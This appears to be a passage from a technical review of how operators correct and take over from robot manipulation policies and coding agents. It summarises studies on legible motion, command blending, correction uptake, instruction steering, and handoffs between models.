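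Knowing the goal sooner may not have mattered, because people waited to step in anyway. They stepped in when only about 4% to 5% of the incompetent robot's path remained, whether its motion was legible or direct, compared with 14% to 16% for the competent robot. Half of the planned failures were also near misses, and people who can tell which hole the robot is aiming for may still not see that the shape will land just beside it. The experiment didn't ask people to guess the goal as the robot moved, so we can't tell whether they understood it sooner but didn't act on it, or didn't understand it sooner. With only ten people per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from legible motion.

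The study reports a large effect of competency, but its figures are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. They report that people corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successes and 9.8% of the competent robot's. The incompetent robot planned 48 failures and 16 successes per person, so people would have left about 5.4 failures and 15.7 successes uncorrected. Failures should then make up about 26% of the incompetent robot's uncorrected attempts, but the reported figure is 4.1%. For the competent robot, the same calculation gives 1%, but the reported figure is 7.1%.

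If the labels for the two robots were swapped, the calculation would give 3.7% and 8.6%, close to the reported 4.1% and 7.1%. In that case, people missed more failures by the competent robot, as the researchers had predicted. The timing results may have the same problem. The comparison of missed and unnecessary corrections across types of motion does not depend on these labels, but the effect of competency remains uncertain until someone checks the data.

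Legibility has a clearer effect when a person and a robot share control. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot infers which object the user wants and helps them reach it. Its movements reveal which object it has inferred, so the user can tell whether it is right. In a simulation with 20 people and two nearby targets, the researchers paused each attempt halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance, and 96% to 99% of the time with legible assistance.

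Fifteen other people then used a real arm to reach one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their joystick input by 27%, but the task took 12% longer (11.1 seconds instead of 9.9). Understanding the robot better did change how people behaved, but mainly by leading them to let it do more, whereas an operator who is taking over needs to take more control. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident but wrong. Legible motion would make the mistake easier to see, but the robot also takes more control when it is confident, which could make the mistake harder to correct.

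Legible motion can also leave the operator with a slightly worse starting point. In the earlier example, if the operator wanted the left cup, the exaggerated path would leave the gripper 32.3 centimetres from it after 10 centimetres of forward movement, instead of 30.9. Noticing the mistake sooner could easily make up for the extra 1.4 centimetres, but an experiment would have to measure both effects. Researchers could have a robot head for the wrong cup along each path and hand over control at a fixed point. In some runs, they would pause the robot and ask the operator which cup it was heading for. In others, the operator would take over, and the researchers would measure how quickly and smoothly the operator reached the right cup.

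### Showing the operator what the system is unsure about

Operators might also take over better if they knew how far to trust the system. Lee, Balachandran and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *SPIRIT* with a robot arm on a flying platform that hangs from a cable. The operator controls the arm remotely with a force-feedback device. A neural network estimates where the target is and how uncertain that estimate is. The software helps pull the arm towards the target when the uncertainty is low, but turns this guidance off and gives the operator full control when the uncertainty passes a threshold. A headset displays the system's confidence and how much control the operator has.

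The researchers asked 15 people with little or no experience to grasp an industrial valve while the vision system failed. All 15 succeeded with SPIRIT, in an average of 78 seconds. With a version that ignored uncertainty and kept its guidance on, only six succeeded, and the average time was 335 seconds. The researchers imitated the failure in that version by making the guidance shake ten times a second, so people had to resist the arm's movements while steering it.

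This result shows that turning off bad guidance helps, but not that displaying uncertainty does, because the version without uncertainty lacked both features. A separate comparison gives some evidence about the display. When people controlled the arm without guidance, 14 of 15 succeeded with the headset and force feedback, and 13 of 15 with an ordinary video screen. Average times were 149 and 160 seconds, respectively, a small difference given how much individual times varied.

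Participants rated the headset 6.8 out of 8 for helping them understand the robot's confidence and level of control, but rated their own ability to predict its behaviour only 5.2. Lee and colleagues collected these ratings at the end and did not test what participants actually knew. A confidence display also depends on the system detecting its own mistakes. If the network assigns high confidence to the wrong location, the guidance stays on and the display encourages the operator to trust that guidance.

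## Does the policy follow a partial correction or work against it?

Operators often want to change one thing a policy is doing and leave the rest to it. If a robot arm is about to carry a cup too close to a kettle, the operator may only need to move it 4 centimetres to the left. Whether this works depends largely on how the correction reaches the policy. In one experiment, people succeeded nearly twice as often when their commands were mixed with the policy's as when they worked alone. But in another, three policies that completed over 90% of their tasks without intervention followed a new instruction mid-task only 25% to 40% of the time. There is much less evidence on whether a small correction lasts once the operator lets go.

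### Three responses to a push

Suppose the operator pushes the arm 4 centimetres to the left and releases it. The policy may treat the push as a disturbance and return to its original path towards the kettle. It may keep the change and continue along a path further to the left. Or it may fail, stalling or tipping the cup, because the push has put the arm in a position that never appeared in the training recordings.

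The arm's initial response to a correction depends on how the policy specifies its actions. If each action is a target position, the rest of the current action chunk pulls the arm back. If each action is a movement from the arm's current position, the 4-centimetre offset remains until the policy makes a new plan.

We can describe the result with a measure called correction uptake, which is this reference's own:

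$$\text{correction uptake} = \frac{\text{lasting change in the path}}{\text{change the operator made}}$$

If a 4-centimetre push leaves the path shifted by 1 centimetre after release, the uptake is 0.25. To measure the lasting shift, a researcher would run the policy from the same saved state with and without the push, then compare the two paths at a fixed time after release, such as one second. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, so each comparison needs several runs.

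An uptake of zero is bad because the operator has to hold the arm away from the kettle the whole time. A very high uptake is also bad. At an uptake of 3, a 4-centimetre push would move the path 12 centimetres, perhaps off the counter, and an accidental 1-centimetre bump would move it 3 centimetres. Even an uptake of 1 can be wrong if it lasts too long, because the operator wants the arm to go around the kettle but still put the cup on the tray.

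Reports of uptake also need to include task success, because a policy that stays wherever the operator leaves it could score close to 1 on uptake without delivering the cup.

### Mixing the operator's commands with the policy's

The blending formula from the first section gives the policy a share α of the command and the operator the rest. The three rules that Zhou and colleagues tested in SAPS differ only in how they set α while the operator is pressing a control:

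- **Full takeover** sets α to 0.
- **Equal blending** sets α to 0.5.
- **Agreement-based blending** depends on the angle θ between the operator's command and the policy's:

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

| Angle between the commands | Policy's share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0° (same direction) | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 60° | 95% | 5% |
| 90° | 50% | 50% |
| 120° | 5% | 95% |
| 180° (opposite directions) | 0.2% | 99.8% |

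The agreement rule lets an operator reverse the arm, which equal blending may not. If the policy moves the cup forward at 4 centimetres per second and the operator pulls back at the same speed, equal blending stops the arm. One simulated task required people to move against the policy for a long time, and Zhou and colleagues think this is why equal blending did poorly there. But the agreement rule makes some other corrections nearly impossible, such as slowing the arm without changing its direction, when the operator has only 0.2% of the command.

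Both blends can fail when the two commands partly disagree. If the policy is steering left around an obstacle and the operator wants to go right, the blended command may drive the arm straight into it. Zhou and colleagues note that users can escape by backing the arm up first.

The 14 participants, 13 of whom also used the real arm, rated their workload from 0 to 100. The table lists these ratings beside the success rates.

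| Method | Success, simulated | Success, real arm | Workload, simulated | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Full takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

All three rules beat remote control alone by a statistically significant margin on the real arm, but only agreement-based blending did so in simulation. People's preferences followed a similar pattern, with seven of 14 ranking agreement-based blending first in simulation and six of 13 ranking full takeover first on the real arm. An operator who wants a partial correction may therefore do best by briefly taking over completely, at least if the policy can resume from where they leave the arm.

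One experienced user with quadriplegia preferred full control, although he completed real tasks 15.5% faster with shared control and succeeded just as often. He rated the workload of shared control between 36.7 and 44.2, compared with 27.5 for remote control alone. Someone who already does a task well may find correcting a policy more tiring than doing the task.

None of the rules stores the operator's movement. Once the operator stops pressing, α returns to 1, and the policy alone determines whether the arm stays on its new path. The gripper is an exception because after a user opens or closes it on the real arm, the policy can't reverse that choice for five seconds, which helps prevent accidental drops. Zhou and colleagues measured whether people completed the task, so their results do not include a measure of uptake for any of the rules.

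### Pushing the arm while the policy runs

An operator standing next to the robot can push the arm directly. Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Compliant Residual DAgger*, mounted a handle on an arm that gives way under force like a spring. The arm's stiffness is about 1,000 newtons per metre, so a steady push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves it about 1 centimetre from the position the policy commands. The policy keeps running, and the operator can feel where it is directing the arm, which isn't possible with full takeover.

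The researchers used 50 episodes of such corrections to train a small extra network that adjusts the policy's movements and controls how hard the robot presses. Success rose from 40% to 100% on standing books up on a shelf, and from 20% to 70% on fitting a belt around two pulleys. When they trained the same kind of network on corrections made by full takeover, success was 55% on the book task and 40% on the belt task, and the robot sometimes made large, jerky movements. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap between the two networks on the belt task could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger gap on the book task.

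These results suggest that partial corrections produce cleaner training data. They do not show whether the corrected attempts went better, or what happened immediately after people let go of the arm. The policy planned only once a second, so a released arm could spring back towards an old plan before the policy had responded to the arm's new position.

### Reading a push as evidence

A push can also show what the person wants. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, point out that robots usually comply while someone pushes them and then resume the original plan. If the person pushed because the plan was wrong, they will have to push again.

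Their robot chooses a path by scoring its features, such as how close the cup stays to the table. Each feature has a weight that represents how much the person cares about it. The robot knows which features matter but starts with the wrong weights. After a push, the software works in three steps. It first bends the planned path in the direction of the push, to estimate the path the person intended. It then compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights:

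$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\text{intended path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big)$$

Here θ is the list of weights, Φ is the list of feature totals for a path, and η controls how much one push changes the weights. The software then plans a new path with the updated weights.

Suppose the planned path scores 0.3 for closeness to the table, the intended path scores 0.5, and η is 0.5. The weight on closeness rises by 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1. The robot may then carry the cup lower for the rest of the task. A push away from one obstacle can also make the robot stay farther from the next one. Correction uptake can therefore exceed 1, which is helpful if the software has interpreted the push correctly.

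Ten people compared this method with a robot that complied with pushes but didn't learn from them. They had to make the robot keep a cup upright, carry the cup closer to the table or avoid a laptop. They pushed the learning robot with less total force and for less time. They rated how well it understood them at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. But they did not find the learning robot more predictable, and some comments suggest that its sudden changes of plan were hard to follow. An operator may therefore get a lasting correction but know less about what the robot will do next.

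The software can also learn something the person did not intend. Someone who pushes the cup towards the table may tilt it by accident, and the update then raises the weight on tilting too. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. They propose updating only the weight on the feature that changed most. If the push changed closeness by 0.20 and tilt by 0.08, only the weight on closeness would change.

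In a simulation with a clumsy person, this rule reduced the average number of time steps that needed correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with 12 people, it led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and to more accurate final weights when both the cup's height and its angle were wrong. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle better but learned the height less accurately. The rule did not significantly reduce how long or how hard people pushed in either case.

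A robot that interprets each push separately can also misread what the person wants. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. A person can correct only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm away from an obstacle squeezes the bag until they move the second. A robot that learns from the first push alone would conclude that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The paper's method evaluates the whole sequence of pushes so far, and it identified people's goals better than methods that used each push separately or only the final path.

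All of this depends on a list of features that engineers choose in advance. If the list doesn't include distance from the kettle, pushing the robot can't teach it to avoid the kettle. A typical VLA model has no such list.

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) adds a similar mechanism outside the VLA model. A person takes over, fixes the problem and explains why, for example that the mug should stay clear of the coffee machine. A second model writes a short program that specifies when this rule applies and how to score violations. The VLA model then proposes several action chunks, and the robot carries out the one with the best score.

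With three to six corrections per task, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages of real tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. After one correction about a coffee machine's steam handle, the researchers steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes, and it avoided a collision every time. The correction kept working well after the original attempt, although the operator had to take over completely to make it.

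### Changing the instruction halfway

Telling the policy to do something else is a larger correction, but it tests the same ability to respond mid-task. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured this by starting a robot on one task and changing the written instruction partway through. Its steerability score is the average success rate on the new task across many pairs of tasks and switching times, with ten attempts for each combination. This test requires many attempts, such as 10 × 9 × 20 × 10 = 18,000 for ten tasks with 20 switching times each.

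In tests on ten simulated tasks in one scene, three VLA models each succeeded over 90% of the time when they did a single task from the start. Their steerability scores, however, were 0.252 for OpenVLA-OFT, 0.295 for MolmoACT and 0.403 for π0.5. The later an operator changed the instruction during the first task, the less likely the model was to succeed.

Chen and colleagues also define a coverage ratio for each pair of tasks:

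$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{states from which the policy can switch in either direction}}{\text{states from which it can complete at least one of the tasks}}$$

If the policy can complete at least one task from 200 sampled states but can switch both ways from only 50 of them, the coverage is 0.25.

The likely cause is the training data. People usually record each task separately, so once a robot is halfway to the oven, every recording from that position continues to the oven. The network can predict the next movement from the camera image and has little reason to use the instruction. To find positions where this happens, the researchers calculate how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action:

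$$I(A; L \mid s) = H(A \mid s) - H(A \mid s, L)$$

Here *H* is uncertainty, *A* is the action, *L* is the instruction and *s* is the current state. If the robot moves left under one of two equally likely instructions and right under the other, the instruction removes one bit of uncertainty about the action. If it moves left under both, the instruction removes none, and changing it will have no effect. This quantity correlated with the steerability score at r = 0.74. Even when the value is high, the robot may respond to the new instruction and still fail.

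Two kinds of extra training raised steerability by about ten percentage points in simulation. The first used short generated movements that connected a state in one task to a similar stage of another, such as just before grasping. The second used the policy's own successful switches.

On a real robot, Chen and colleagues used only the first kind and report that steering success rose to 73%, compared with 7% for the original policy and 33% for a version trained on ordinary recordings of the separate tasks. Their results for five individual switches average 84%, 24% and 40% respectively, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the ranking is the same. In one switch, from closing the oven to putting a bowl on a shelf, ordinary training cut success from 100% to 0%. This drop fits the idea that practising tasks separately can make a robot harder to redirect, but the success rates for individual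 switches are all multiples of 20%, so each probably comes from only about five attempts.

### Drawing a line or writing a sentence

Operators can also correct a robot without holding a controller or touching the arm. In Zou, Shi and colleagues' *RoboPrompt* (2026), a person draws a line on the camera image, marks a target or gives a rough direction. A small model turns this input into a draft action chunk. The software adds noise to the draft, and the policy removes the noise in several steps, which pulls the draft towards movements the policy would normally make.

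The amount of noise determines how much of the correction the robot keeps. The robot carries out the draft unchanged if there is no noise, and does what the policy would have done anyway if the noise is at its maximum. RoboPrompt increases the noise with each new chunk. For example, a system might start at 20% and add 20 percentage points each time, so the fifth chunk would come from the policy alone. The correction's influence fades at a rate the designer chooses, which suits an operator who wants to steer the robot around a kettle and then return to the task.

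Zou and colleagues measured prompt alignment, the share of corrections after which the robot moved in the requested direction. It was between 97.1% and 100% for three policies. One policy, FastWAM, moved in the requested direction every time, but its average task progress was still only 52.3% to 62.3%, depending on the target, compared with 46.2% without corrections. Prompt alignment doesn't measure how far the robot moved or how long the change lasted.

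After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress with RoboPrompt as experienced users, though they needed more corrections. Experienced users could anticipate failures and prevent them.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) presents CorrectVLA, a system for making small corrections between attempts. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the software adds that movement to the policy's actions on later attempts.

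A small push helps only when the robot is doing the right thing by the wrong amount. Such errors accounted for 22% to 23% of the failing instructions for the two policies the researchers examined. In most other cases, the robot had misunderstood the instruction or picked the wrong object, which a small push could not fix. In simulation, retrying with a correction succeeded after 65 of 139 failed attempts on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones. The researchers did not compare this with retrying without a correction, so some of these retries may have succeeded by chance.

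On a real arm whose base had been moved, one correction for each failing batch of ten trials raised success from 10 of 30 to 30 of 30 in each of two conditions. With a new object, success rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Attempts to fold a shirt and stack boxes failed every time, with or without a correction.

CorrectVLA also shows that a persistent correction can do harm. The researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, including those that would have succeeded anyway. It fixed five of the nine failures but made eight of the 41 successes fail, so the number of successes fell from 41 to 38.

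### Why the policy responds late

A policy that commits to an action chunk cannot take a correction into account until it makes a new plan. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, calculate the delay for any sudden event, which could include an operator's push. Let $T_{\text{plan}}$ be the time the policy needs to compute a plan and $T_{\text{run}}$ the time the robot spends carrying out each chunk. If the robot stops while the policy plans, the average delay is

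$$1.5\,T_{\text{plan}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{run}}$$

and the longest is $2\,T_{\text{plan}} + T_{\text{run}}$, which occurs when the push comes just after the policy has taken its camera image. If the policy plans while the robot is still moving, the average is $T_{\text{plan}} + 0.5\,T_{\text{run}}$ and the longest is $T_{\text{plan}} + T_{\text{run}}$.

Suppose planning takes 0.1 seconds and the robot carries out each chunk of eight actions in 0.27 seconds, as in the earlier example. If the robot stops while it plans, it responds to a correction after 0.28 seconds on average and 0.47 at most. With 16 actions per chunk, these delays rise to 0.42 and 0.73 seconds. An operator who gives the arm a quick nudge may have let go by then, and may mistake the policy's late response for resistance.

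Blending lets the operator's command take effect sooner. On the real arm in SAPS, the software blended the operator's and the policy's commands 15 times a second, but the policy replanned only about twice a second. The operator's part of the blend was therefore current, while the policy's part could be about half a second old.

Shorter chunks do not always help. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, had a robot pick cubes off a conveyor belt and varied how many actions it carried out before planning again. One version of the policy succeeded most often with five actions (71.1%), and a version with more training succeeded most often with 15 (66.7%). The second version barely moved at the start of each chunk, so frequent planning made it repeat its slow start. When policies carried out ten actions at a time, those that stopped the robot to plan succeeded in 20% of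 trials, while those that planned during movement succeeded in 60% to 75%.

Another option is to vary how many actions the robot carries out before replanning. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) proposes carrying out fewer when the robot is grasping or placing something. Li, Han and colleagues instead tested replanning when the policy was uncertain, but this never beat the best fixed number of actions. They point out that a policy can be confident even though an object is about to move. It could be just as confident when an operator is about to push the arm. These experiments involved moving objects, though, and nobody corrected the robot by hand.

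### A common test for corrections

The studies above measured different things, including task success, the force people used, the weights a robot learned and the direction it moved, so their results can't show which policy follows a small correction best. They also don't show how the response to a correction changes with its size and timing. For example, two policies could both have an average uptake of 0.5 if one kept half of every push and the other ignored small pushes and kept all of the large ones. The second would be safer against accidental bumps but frustrating for an operator making a fine adjustment.

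A common test could start every policy from the same saved states and apply pushes of 1, 2, 4 and 8 centimetres in several directions. The pushes would come both early in the task and just before a grasp, and both at the start of an action chunk and near its end. Researchers would record how much of the correction the policy had taken up at several times after release, and whether it still finished the task. Simulated pushes would make the test repeatable, but people would also need to apply some by hand, because they adjust their force when the arm resists. The test should also include accidental bumps, which a good policy would mostly ignore.

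## How much effort does it take to resume work a software agent left unfinished?

A software agent is a language model that uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task. A successor is the person or agent that continues a task another agent began. When a software agent stops halfway, researchers can make exact copies of the files it leaves behind and have many successors resume the same work under different conditions.

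In the most detailed experiments, other models rather than people resume the work. Models that received a record of the earlier work typically took 20% to 59% fewer steps than models that received only the files. The record improved task completion less than it reduced steps, and it sometimes made the result worse. Experiments with people are less direct, but they suggest that someone can supervise an agent throughout a task and still understand its work poorly.

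### Freezing a half-finished task

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a repository, the files that make up a program. It has changed two files and run one test when someone stops it. Researchers save the repository at that moment and give every successor an identical copy. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores the saved state before each attempt and lets the successor act only after checks, such as comparing database values, confirm that the copy is right.

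Giving each successor the same repository separates the effort of getting oriented from the condition of the task. If one successor gets only the files and another also gets a log of the first agent's actions, both start with the same half-fixed bug, so any consistent difference between them comes from the log. That difference shows how much of the effort of getting oriented a record can save. Measuring all of that effort would also require a successor that already knows the work, such as the first agent continuing without a break.

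### What a record of the earlier work saves

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, used 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from public code repositories, each with tests that check the repair. Qwen, an open model, began every task, and the researchers stopped it at up to three points: after its first change to the code, after the next test result, and after its first change in response to a failed test. All 75 tasks reached the first two points and 31 reached the third, which gave 181 handoff points.

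Three models then took over at each point: Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral. Each did so four times, with a different view of the earlier work:

- Repository only: the files and the original task description.
- Raw trace: the same, plus the full log of what the first agent did and saw.
- Summary notes: the same files and description, plus a short prose account that Qwen wrote from the log.
- Structured notes: the same files and description, plus a form with fixed fields, such as which files had changed, what the last test showed, what was still uncertain and what to do next.

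This made 2,172 takeovers (181 × 4 × 3). The researchers counted each action by the model and each response from its tools as one step. The table gives the median number of steps and the share of tasks solved.

| Successor | Repository only | Raw trace | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 steps, 46.4% | 41 steps, 52.5% | 53 steps, 51.4% | 55 steps, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 steps, 42.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 39 steps, 43.6% |
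| Devstral | 175 steps, 34.3% | 73 steps, 49.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

Successors given records also processed 42% to 63% less text in total. The raw trace made the first prompt about 12 times longer, but a model processes its prompt again at every step, so taking fewer steps more than made up for the added length.

The savings look smaller when each run is compared with the repository-only run from the same handoff point. For Qwen with the raw trace, the median fell by 59%, but the 95% confidence interval for the saving in this paired comparison was 42% to 50%. For Gemma with structured notes, the interval was only 1% to 18%.

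The raw trace significantly raised the share of tasks solved for all three successors, while the notes did so only for Devstral. Part of Devstral's gain came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 repositories, Qwen had already fixed the problem before the researchers stopped it. Devstral kept these repairs intact 77.0% of the time when it had only the files, and at least 93.4% of the time when it had any of the records. Summary notes helped it solve 17 more tasks, 13 of which Qwen had already fixed.

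Successors failed to complete most unfinished tasks, even with a record. In the 110 repositories that still needed a repair, successors given only the files completed 13.6% to 23.6% of tasks, depending on the model. When given the record that worked best for each model, they completed 23.6% to 28.2%.

Qwen resuming its own work with the full log is this experiment's closest match to a warm successor. Starting from the files alone took 58 more steps than that at the median and lowered the success rate by 6.1 percentage points. The comparison is imperfect because the instructions told Qwen that the log came from a previous agent.

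KC and Budathoki also had all three models begin the tasks, to test whether the effort of resuming depends on which model started the work. Working from the files alone, Devstral needed a median of 175 steps to take over from Qwen, 179 from Gemma and 173 from another copy of itself. Files left by the three models therefore seem to take about the same effort to resume from. The comparison is rough, though, because each model produced its own set of handoff points.

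### Why takeovers after a failed test cost the most

Successors that had only the files needed the most steps when they took over after the first agent had seen a test fail and made one change in response. For Qwen, the median was 122 steps, compared with 101 after the first change to the code and 93 after the first test result. Gemma and Devstral also needed the most steps at this point.

KC and Budathoki attribute this to information missing from the files. Suppose a test fails because the program can't handle an empty list, and the agent adds a line that makes the program stop early. A successor that finds this line can't tell whether it is the fix, an experiment or a mistake. Without the log, which would have supplied this information, the successor has to work out which test matters, run it again and reconstruct the reason for the change.

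However, the 31 tasks that reached this point were probably harder than average. Given only the files, Qwen solved 35.5% of them, compared with 49.3% of all 75 tasks when it took over after the first change. Harder bugs may account for some of the extra steps. Comparing all three handoff points within the same 31 tasks would separate the effect of harder bugs from the effect of the handoff point.

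The gains from records somewhat support the missing-information explanation. The raw trace raised success after a failed test by 12.9 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Devstral, larger gains than at either earlier point. Gemma did not fit the pattern, because summary notes lowered its success by 6.5 points, or two tasks out of 31.

### Taking over from a weaker or stronger model

A record can also pass on the first agent's mistakes. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) paired a cheaper, weaker model with a stronger one from the same company: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. One model began each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the other took over at one of seven points if the task was still running. These points ranged from the step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended to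 the step by which half had ended. The second model always started with the files the first had changed, along with the full history, a summary or no history.

| Handoff | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Full history | Summary by the first model | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku to Opus | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 68.8% | 79.7% |
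| Opus to Haiku | 54.6% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 66.8% | 60.9% |
| Sol to Luna | 63.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% | 79.8% | 75.4% |

The percentages are shares of tasks solved. The results for each model alone differ between rows because each comparison includes only tasks still running at the switch.

To compare the pairs, the researchers calculated how much of the stronger model's advantage each handoff preserved:

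$$\text{quality recovery} = 100 \times \frac{\text{success after handoff} - \text{success of weaker model}}{\text{success of stronger model} - \text{success of weaker model}}$$

When Sol took over from Luna without the history, the recovery was 100 × (79.7 − 58.7) / (83.7 − 58.7) = 84%. With the full history, it was 36%. Stronger models did best when they didn't see the weaker model's history, but having no history was the worst condition for weaker models taking over from stronger ones.

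The results also roughly separate the harm done by the inherited file changes from the harm done by the history. Opus solved 79.2% of tasks from a fresh start, 72.4% when it inherited Haiku's file changes, and 69.2% when it inherited the history as well. The changes therefore lowered its success rate by 6.8 points and the history by another 3.2. For Sol, the corresponding drops were 4.0 and 12.2 points.

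Starting again was sometimes the best way to take over. Having Opus continue from Haiku's full history cost an average of $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's work and running Opus from the beginning cost $0.90, including what was already spent on Haiku, and solved more tasks. Continuing was expensive because each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary.

Measuring effort requires measuring success too, because step counts alone can mislead. In the GPT pair, runs that switched from Luna to Sol averaged 17 steps with the full history and 25 without it, but the runs with the history solved far fewer tasks. Sol may have accepted Luna's conclusions instead of checking them.

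### Why full history helps in some studies and hurts in others

Two other benchmarks also give conflicting results about full history. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) introduced HSC-Bench, which measures how accurately six receiving models continue earlier work on 1,039 tasks. In 300 of them, the receiver must find the code relevant to a problem after another model has searched for ten steps. The other 739 are invented tasks in which the receiver continues a conversation, an online order or a report on coding work. For example, if the first model has already changed a delivery address, the receiver should report the change without making it again.

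The researchers compared structured notes with an excerpt of the same length from the end of the log. They scored how well each receiver found relevant code on a scale from 0 to 1, penalising both missed relevant lines and irrelevant lines returned. Structured notes raised every receiver's score by 0.114 to 0.162, with GPT-5.4's rising from 0.075 to 0.229. The largest gains came when the first model had seen a relevant file early on but the file did not appear in the excerpt.

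In the invented tasks, the receivers met every requirement 27.5% to 44.7% of the time with the excerpt, 36.5% to 52.1% with structured notes and 42.2% to 57.9% with the full history. All six models did best with the full history. But when the researchers also required the reported order status to match what the tool had shown, five of the six models did worse with the notes than with the excerpt, although four of those differences could be due to chance.

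Even with the full history, receivers did not always work out what remained to be done. GPT-5.4 met every requirement in 57.9% of tasks with the full history, but in 85.3% when the researchers told it the correct state of the task. Receivers also occasionally ignored clear information. In 2 of 114 continuations with structured notes, they repeated an address change that the notes listed as complete.

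*ContinuityBench* interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash during three existing benchmarks and had them resume from the same live environment. Average success fell from 41.7% without an interruption to 28.0% with one. The models resumed with no context, with a structured summary, or with the summary and the full history of actions. The summary alone did better than the summary with the history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and type of interruption. If the two were equally good, there would be a 24% chance of the summary alone doing better in at least 11 combinations, so this is weak evidence that adding the full history hurts.

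The relative ability of the two models probably explains much of the conflict between *Handoff Debt* and *The Handoff Tax*. In *Handoff Debt*, the log came from a model of similar size to the one taking over. In *The Handoff Tax*, the full history did the most harm when a stronger model inherited a weaker model's reasoning. Even a small amount of inherited text can help or hurt. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write the early turns of a conversation and another write only the last, which changed results by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

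The history is also more valuable when the successor can't find the same information elsewhere. A strong model can learn much of what it needs about a bug from the task description and the files. An order task may depend on a choice the customer made earlier, which only the history contains, and Li, Maeda and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that required such information. Web research falls in between. When Sol took over from Luna on 200 difficult search questions, it recovered 95.8% of its quality advantage with the full history and needed about three fewer steps than from a fresh start.

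The instructions given to successors may matter too. KC and Budathoki told successors that the log came from a previous agent and that they should check it against the files. Ganz and colleagues passed on the full history without saying that another model had written it. Neither team varied only the instructions, so the size of any effect is unknown.

### People who continue code written with AI

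People sometimes fix an agent's code after a project accepts it, but the same agent does so more often. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 agent-written code changes that popular projects had accepted. Of the 263 later fixes they confirmed, the same agent made 69.6% and people made 27.4%. They recorded who made each fix but not how long it took.

METR (2025), which evaluates AI systems, estimated how long a person would need to make 15 agent-written code changes acceptable to a project, but did not time anyone doing the work. The average estimate was 42 minutes, or 26 minutes for changes that had already passed the tests. The original human developers had taken 1.3 hours on average, so starting from an agent's attempt would save nearly half the time if the estimates are right.

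Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, timed people who continued a stranger's code. One group of developers added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The researchers then randomly assigned these versions to new developers, who extended them without AI. Among the 75 who finished, mostly professionals, the median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect of AI assistance on the next developer's time could plausibly be anything from 90 minutes saved to 38 minutes added.

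These developers had not seen the code before, but the work they took over was finished, and a person had guided the AI throughout. The experiment also took place in late 2024, before coding agents were common. Only a third of the 225 people assigned to the second task submitted a valid solution, so the times leave out anyone who gave up.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested what happens when people lose the agent they have been using. They asked 54 computer science students to build a website for a variation of tic-tac-toe. One group had an agent that edited their code directly, while the other had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic examples. Both groups then had 20 minutes to add features such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

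Students who used the agent built better websites at first than those who used the chatbot, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend the website, they did only slightly better than the chatbot group, and they did worse once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version.

These students had written the prompts and accepted or rejected the agent's changes, yet their scores were low, which suggests that supervising an agent may not keep a person ready to take over. The few students who accepted changes one file at a time answered 77.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.5% for those who let changes through automatically. But the more careful students also knew more about web programming beforehand, so careful review may not have caused the whole difference.

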